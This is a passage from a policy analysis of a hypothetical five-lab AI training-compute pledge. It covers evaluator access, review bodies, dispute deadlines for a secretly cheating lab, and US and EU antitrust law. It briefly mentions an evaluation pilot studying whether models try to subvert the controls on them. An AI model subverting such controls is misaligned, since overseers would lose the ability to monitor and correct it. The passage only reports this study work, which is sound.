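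With no agreed ruling, each government judged for itself. In 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer keep to the limits of SALT II, a treaty it had observed without ratifying. Relations were so bad by then that a better commission might not have saved the limits. But the Krasnoyarsk facts were unusually clear, and the commission still could not act on them because the accused had a veto. Five labs that promised to resolve disputes "by consultation" would create the same kind of body, in which an accused lab could block a ruling.

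### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from rival operators visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The industry's chief executives see the grades, but the public does not. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

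INPO's head, James Ellis, described its record in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the early 1980s the typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and ran at 63 percent of its capacity. By 2010 it had none in a typical year and ran above 90 percent. These large, measurable improvements cannot all be credited to INPO, because the government regulator also became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident, and no group of plants went without INPO for comparison.

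Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO relied on that regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but it kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, which led the company's top executives to leave. Neither body noticed that acid was eating through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found the damage in 2002.

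Nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to police one another, because an accident at any plant could close all of them. AI labs share some of that risk. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching a neighbour to run its reactor better. AI labs compete for the same customers, and their peer reviewers would learn a competitor's secrets.

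### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has given METR the widest access of any outside evaluator described here. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

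Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. A compute pledge needs roughly this arrangement, but the ban on seeing model architecture could be an obstacle. If the ban covers parameter count, METR could not estimate a run's compute from model size and would have to calculate it from the number of chips and hours used.

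Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators also should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing one lab's goodwill would not bankrupt it. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, so METR would lose its access if it lost Anthropic's goodwill.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner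 workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Under the conditions he quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but OpenAI's interest still makes it an awkward choice as a neutral judge.

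Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of assessment teams and picks the staff they can interview. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but independent researchers make similar complaints. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These restrictions would matter a great deal for a compute pledge, because an employee who knows about an unlisted cluster is unlikely to be among those OpenAI picks for interviews.

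All four assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. A lab could pass all four while training far above a compute ceiling. The review body for a pledge would need some of the same people, plus accountants and data-centre engineers.

### Auditors, directors and government testers

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor to assess whether its safety controls work. The board committee receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though her own firm sells AI assurance.

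A board committee is the only body here that could plausibly stop a training run, because a board can overrule a chief executive. But its members depend on the company for their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so committee members who stopped his largest training run might soon lose their seats. A committee also oversees only one company and has no standing to judge a complaint about another.

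Some governments run testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund them and ministers or officials appoint their leaders, which protects them from the labs' influence but not from political influence. They test models that companies agree to share, but these voluntary agreements don't let them block a release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept the rules private. Secret rules would be a serious problem in a dispute between rival labs, because the losing lab could not tell whether the reviewers had treated it like the others.

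| Body | What it can see | Who chooses or pays it | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk assessors see | Anthropic chooses; METR raises its own funds | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI chooses | No |
| Accord auditors | Evidence on whether safety controls work | Each company hires its own | No |
| Accord board committees | Reports from auditors and internal teams | Each company's board | Possibly, by overruling managers |
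| Government institutes | Models that companies share | Governments | Not under voluntary testing |

### Warning and stopping

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop now belong to different parties, with nothing connecting them. Evaluators can inspect and warn, but control, in the paper's sense, also requires somebody who can interrupt the work early enough to change the outcome.

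Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a bank supervisor has three things these evaluators lack: pay that the bank cannot cut off, a known procedure for getting from a question to an order, and the power to act at the end of that procedure. They would give a supervisor authority over a short published list of actions, including the start of any training run above a stated compute threshold. An emergency stop would be brief unless an independent body extended it, and the lab would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give their name and a reason.

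The paper also recommends that the supervisor record its decisions not to act. Switzerland's bank regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor with the right to stop training might likewise never use it. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper acknowledges that its examples from other fields do not prove the design would work for AI.

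A pooled fund would pay the supervisors, to protect their independence as reviewers. The paper's term sheet for a separate independent body caps any single contribution at 20 percent of the budget. That body would judge labs' public answers about who controls their systems. Under the same cap, the five labs in the pledge could cover the supervisors' budget only by paying equal shares, even though A has three times as much compute as E. If one lab left, the other four could supply only 80 percent. The fund would therefore need outside contributors from the start, and the term sheet suggests large investors.

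The paper's other proposal requires little enough that a lab could adopt it alone. For each new generation of models, the lab would publish how long the model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose building takes six months and review takes two. If AI-assisted research later cuts building to six weeks while review still takes two months, reviewers who take one model at a time fall about two weeks further behind with every generation. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work review debt.

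They do not claim that any ratio between review time and building time is safe. A long review can still be poor, and a lab can shorten its apparent building time by starting to measure it late. They therefore ask each lab to state beforehand which checks it must finish before its next big step. This disclosure would also help a compute pledge by showing whether a ceiling was giving reviewers time to catch up.

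### Lab C and the 30-day ruling

Suppose lab C starts the secret run in month 12 of the five-lab pledge. As in the earlier example, the run passes the ceiling on day 39 and finishes on day 96. If labs report every two weeks, the report on day 42 is the first that could reveal the excess. B files a claim on day 45, and the review body must rule by day 75, three weeks before the run finishes. If the body gave itself another 30 days, it would rule on day 105, nine days after the run finished.

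Thirty days is a short time for this work. Mother Jones reported that outside investigators got six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents whose output was often wrong or incomplete. A review body would do better to have staff in place, with access to the logs, before anyone files a claim.

The voting rule affects how often the body fails to decide. If each lab appointed one member and C's stepped aside, the other four could tie. If the panel instead had three outsiders, each with an independent 80 percent chance of reading the evidence correctly, a majority would detect a real breach about 90 percent of the time and convict an innocent lab about 10 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would cut wrongful convictions to under 1 percent, but the panel would split in 48 percent of cases. Real members would see the same evidence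 and tend to make the same mistakes, so they would split less often, but a unanimity requirement would still leave many cases to the default rule.

The table compares two defaults for the day the deadline passes without a ruling. It assumes the late ruling comes on day 105 and is correct, and that A, once free, needs 96 days to match C's model.

| Default on day 75 | If C exceeded the limit | If C did not |
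|---|---|---|
| All labs stay bound | A can match C's model on day 201, 105 days after C finishes | The pledge continues |
| The other labs are free | A can match it on day 171, 75 days after C finishes | The largest run can triple, and the last three and a half months of the pledge are lost |

Staying bound by mistake gives C another month's lead, while releasing everyone by mistake loses three and a half months of restraint. If the labs considered a month of C's lead as bad as a lost month of restraint, staying bound would be the better default unless the chance that C had cheated was above 78 percent. With only one month of the pledge left, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

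The defaults also change how labs behave. If all labs stay bound until the review body rules, a guilty C will lose records and dispute every request until its model is finished. If the limit lapses when the body fails to rule, a lab that wants to leave can file a weak claim and hope for a deadlock.

An interim halt would remove much of C's reason to stall, because C would want a quick ruling once its run had stopped. If the body had good grounds for suspicion, C would stop the disputed run on day 45, at about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, while the others stayed bound. To discourage rivals from filing claims just to delay C, a lab whose claim had no reasonable basis would have to suspend its own largest run for as many days as C's was halted.

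C might refuse to halt or to hand over its logs. Inspectors can establish a refusal much faster than they can reconstruct a training run, so the pledge could treat a refusal as a breach. The ceiling for the other labs could then rise to the suspected size of C's run, much as the 1936 naval treaty let its parties exceed the limits only as far as necessary. If C cooperates fully and the panel still cannot agree, all the labs should stay bound by the pledge, and C could use the chips again for runs below the ceiling with an inspector watching.

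## Competition law and the legal force of a pledge

The five-lab pledge gives rival labs a common ceiling, a way to detect violations and a panel to settle disputes. A cartel needs much the same things, so in the United States labs could face lawsuits for keeping the pledge, even though breaking it might carry no penalty.

### How a US court would classify a shared ceiling

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways. Some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, are automatically (*per se*) illegal. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that they harmed competition, and the Justice Department can prosecute the people who made them. Courts assess most other agreements case by case, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that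 the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also has competitive benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them.

Holland & Knight's legal guide *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the court found that the agreement did nothing else, a safety justification would probably not save it. Labs might answer that training compute is an input to production. In the allocation Dean and Larsen imagine for a lab that slows down, the share of compute serving customers rises from 21 to 52 percent, so people could use more AI than before. But they would be using older models, and a pledge that delays the largest runs by about ten months weakens competition to build better ones.

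David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of *ancillary restraints* protects them. Under it, courts assess a restriction case by case if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs have undermined this defence by announcing the slowdown itself. If they had set out to write safety protocols together, slower releases would have been a side effect. The five-lab pledge has the same weakness because the ceiling is its main purpose.

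### Safety as a justification

In a case-by-case assessment, a plaintiff would argue that each lab could slow down alone. The labs could cite Gan's finding that one lab's restraint reduces risk far less than a common rule does. This finding would help the labs only if the court counted lower risk as a benefit.

The main precedent, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is discouraging. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and a group of competitors could not overrule that choice because they considered it dangerous. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, although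 the lawyers said that better pay would improve the representation.

One expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from offsetting lost competition with safety benefits. Labs would probably do better to show a benefit within the market, for example that businesses would buy more AI if they trusted it. They could support that claim with sales data, whereas the evidence on catastrophic risk consists largely of disputed forecasts.

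### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". European officials would therefore not need to decide whether training compute counts as output. Companies can still defend an agreement by proving that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is necessary, and that substantial competition remains.

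In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission accepted such a defence from washing machine manufacturers that had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission calculated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefit to society would be worth several times the added cost. In 2021, by contrast, it fined German carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fines at about a billion dollars.

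A compute pledge is more like the washing-machine agreement, because it is meant to reduce harm to other people. But the benefit of a training ceiling can't be calculated from electricity savings, as the benefit of that agreement could. The EU's top competition official also thinks rivalry among AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, so the Commission may be hard to persuade.

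### Five legal routes

*Parallel unilateral action* is the safest route. A lab may slow down alone, and its rivals may follow, as long as each decides independently. Courts infer an agreement from parallel conduct only with further evidence, such as private exchanges of information or behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases about hotels that used shared pricing software. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels, but in July 2026 another revived a case against Atlantic City casinos, citing their alleged exchange of current, nonpublic data. Notices of training runs also contain current, nonpublic information. The casinos' data went through a third party, so sending notices through one would protect labs only if it withheld commercially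 sensitive details from their rivals.

A lab that publicly offers to extend a delay if named rivals join might face a competition charge for the offer alone. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, charged the coupon publisher Valassis with using a call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted. A lab could reduce the risk by tying its decision to public facts, such as an independent estimate of the largest training run so far, instead of to its rivals' promises.

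Labs could also follow *a standard set by an independent body*. Courts usually assess safety standards case by case if the process is fair, but competitors can corrupt the process. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of the makers. An independent body could publish a recommended ceiling, revise it and certify compliance. The legal danger would return if the labs promised one another to follow the ceiling.

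The Justice Department can issue a *business review letter* stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have submitted. Labs could submit a pledge with all five clauses and see which ones the department objected to. However, the letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and Just Security warns that such reviews often take months. The department might also need to review the pledge again if the labs changed the rule for adjusting the ceiling.

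*Joint research law* offers limited protection for a compute ceiling. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to assess joint research case by case. If the partners notify the government within 90 days, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act could protect shared work on auditing tools, but it generally excludes agreements that, like a compute ceiling, restrict the partners' other research. It gives similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

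The strongest existing antitrust protection comes from a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president organise industry for national defence. The president must find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. Past agreements have mostly helped companies increase supply, such as of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic, so an agreement to limit AI training would be unusual.

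| Route | Subscription threshold | Prior notice | Provisional unilateral action | Review body | Expiry clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel unilateral action | Endangered, especially if it names rivals | Safe in general public terms; risky in private among rivals | Permitted | Each lab hires its own | Each lab sets its own date |
| Independent standard | Risky; labs must stay free to ignore the standard | Permitted, to the standards body | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, as a review date |
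| Business review letter | Possible if the department accepts it | Possible, with safeguards | Permitted without a letter | Possible | Possible |
| Joint research law | No protection for a ceiling | Only what the research needs | Permitted, but the law adds nothing | Protects shared tools | Permitted |
| Defense Production Act | Permitted if officials approve | Permitted if officials approve | Permitted, but protection starts on approval | Under government supervision | Built in, at five years |

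The subscription threshold is the hardest clause to protect because it makes each lab's restraint depend on the others' and has to cover most of the industry to be useful. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and that one think tank has proposed that new ones protect joint research by companies with up to 25 percent of a market. A pledge that starts only when labs with 75 percent of compute have joined could not fit within that limit.

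Penalties for outsiders are even riskier. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, but labs that jointly refused to deal with a non-signatory could face a claim of an illegal boycott.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government did not have to join the labs' talks but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for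 a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large labs writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

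Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two federal agencies told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance.

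Altman and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. Labs can probably exchange incident reports and test methods under existing law. But none of these officials said that existing law would also permit a common limit on training, and according to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not settle questions about the pace of development. Amodei's caution therefore seems justified for a pledge that sets a common limit.

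On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone. They object to companies that "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. That phrase closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case.

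The alleged agreement consists largely of an essay and rivals' public replies to it, with no common schedule or limit. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that they lost anything. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. A signed pledge with a FLOP ceiling would give future plaintiffs much better evidence on both points. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the alleged agreement was illegal.

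Congress had begun work on a narrower exemption before Amodei's essay. In June Representative Bob Latta proposed adding one to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered companies that exchange information solely to coordinate ways of reducing certain AI security risks, and it listed delay as one of those ways. In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill aimed at threats such as foreign theft of American models. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together and prove that they qualified for protection. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. The bill probably would not cover a general ceiling on training, because such a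 ceiling addresses much more than security threats from adversaries.

The defence bill was stuck in the Senate in early November, when MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that a vote to begin debate had failed in July. The same article shows that a temporary exemption can be fragile. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to end in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. If labs relied on such an exemption, their pledge should suspend the shared ceiling and private notices on the day the exemption lapsed.

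### What could hold a signatory to its promise

Labs that exchange promises of restraint have the basic elements of a contract. But US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law, so lab C could defend a suit over its secret run by arguing that the ceiling was illegal. Even if the pledge was lawful, A and B would struggle to calculate how much they had lost because of C's lead. The labs could agree in advance on a fixed payment for a breach, as long as it was a reasonable estimate of the loss, since courts strike out sums meant as punishment. Anthropic's delay lacks the basic elements of a contract because nobody gave the company anything in return.

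The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. It would have to show that a lab's claim about training was misleading and likely to influence customers. A promise the lab never meant to keep would meet this test more easily than one it made sincerely and later dropped. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company violates the order. The FTC might also hesitate to punish a lab for leaving a pact among rivals, because its chairman is suspicious of AI companies that seek an antitrust exemption.

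Customers can sue as well. In November 2026 a federal judge let subscribers pursue claims for deceptive advertising and breach of contract over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. Those subscribers say they got less than they paid for. But a customer of a lab that secretly broke a compute pledge might have received a better model, and so would find it hard to claim a loss.

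Securities law puts more pressure on listed companies. Investors can sue over false statements that matter to the share price, and the rules are especially strict for a prospectus like the one in which Anthropic disclosed its delay. Courts tend to dismiss vague assurances about safety, so a date or a FLOP figure would be easier to enforce. But the law requires only that a company tell the truth about its restraint, so the company may drop it openly. In effect, securities law supports a duty to give notice before leaving a pledge much better than it supports the compute ceiling itself. A company that stays silent may also escape liability, unless its silence makes its other statements misleading.

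California comes closest to enforcing a safety promise directly. Under a law in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework for their frontier models and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little next to the value of a frontier model. A lab could write its compute limit into that framework, but it could also revise the framework later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

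Anthropic's draft federal bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would override some state laws, including California's. It would let a judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but a lab could exceed a voluntary training ceiling without creating such a risk.

### What remains unenforceable

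A joint statement without a contract gives rivals no right to sue, and the review body's rulings would bind the labs only if a valid contract made them binding. A condition such as being "satisfied" with progress on safety gives a court little to test. Even with a sound contract, a lab trying to stop a rival's training run would have to win a court order within weeks, before the model was finished. If the rival were foreign, the lab would also need a court with power over the rival's data centres.

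Labs can improve their legal position by each signing a separate contract with an auditor. The contract would give the auditor access to the lab's logs and the right to disclose that the lab had exceeded its own announced limit, but not the power to make it stop. These contracts would be enforceable without a promise among rivals, provided they were not a disguised way of making one.
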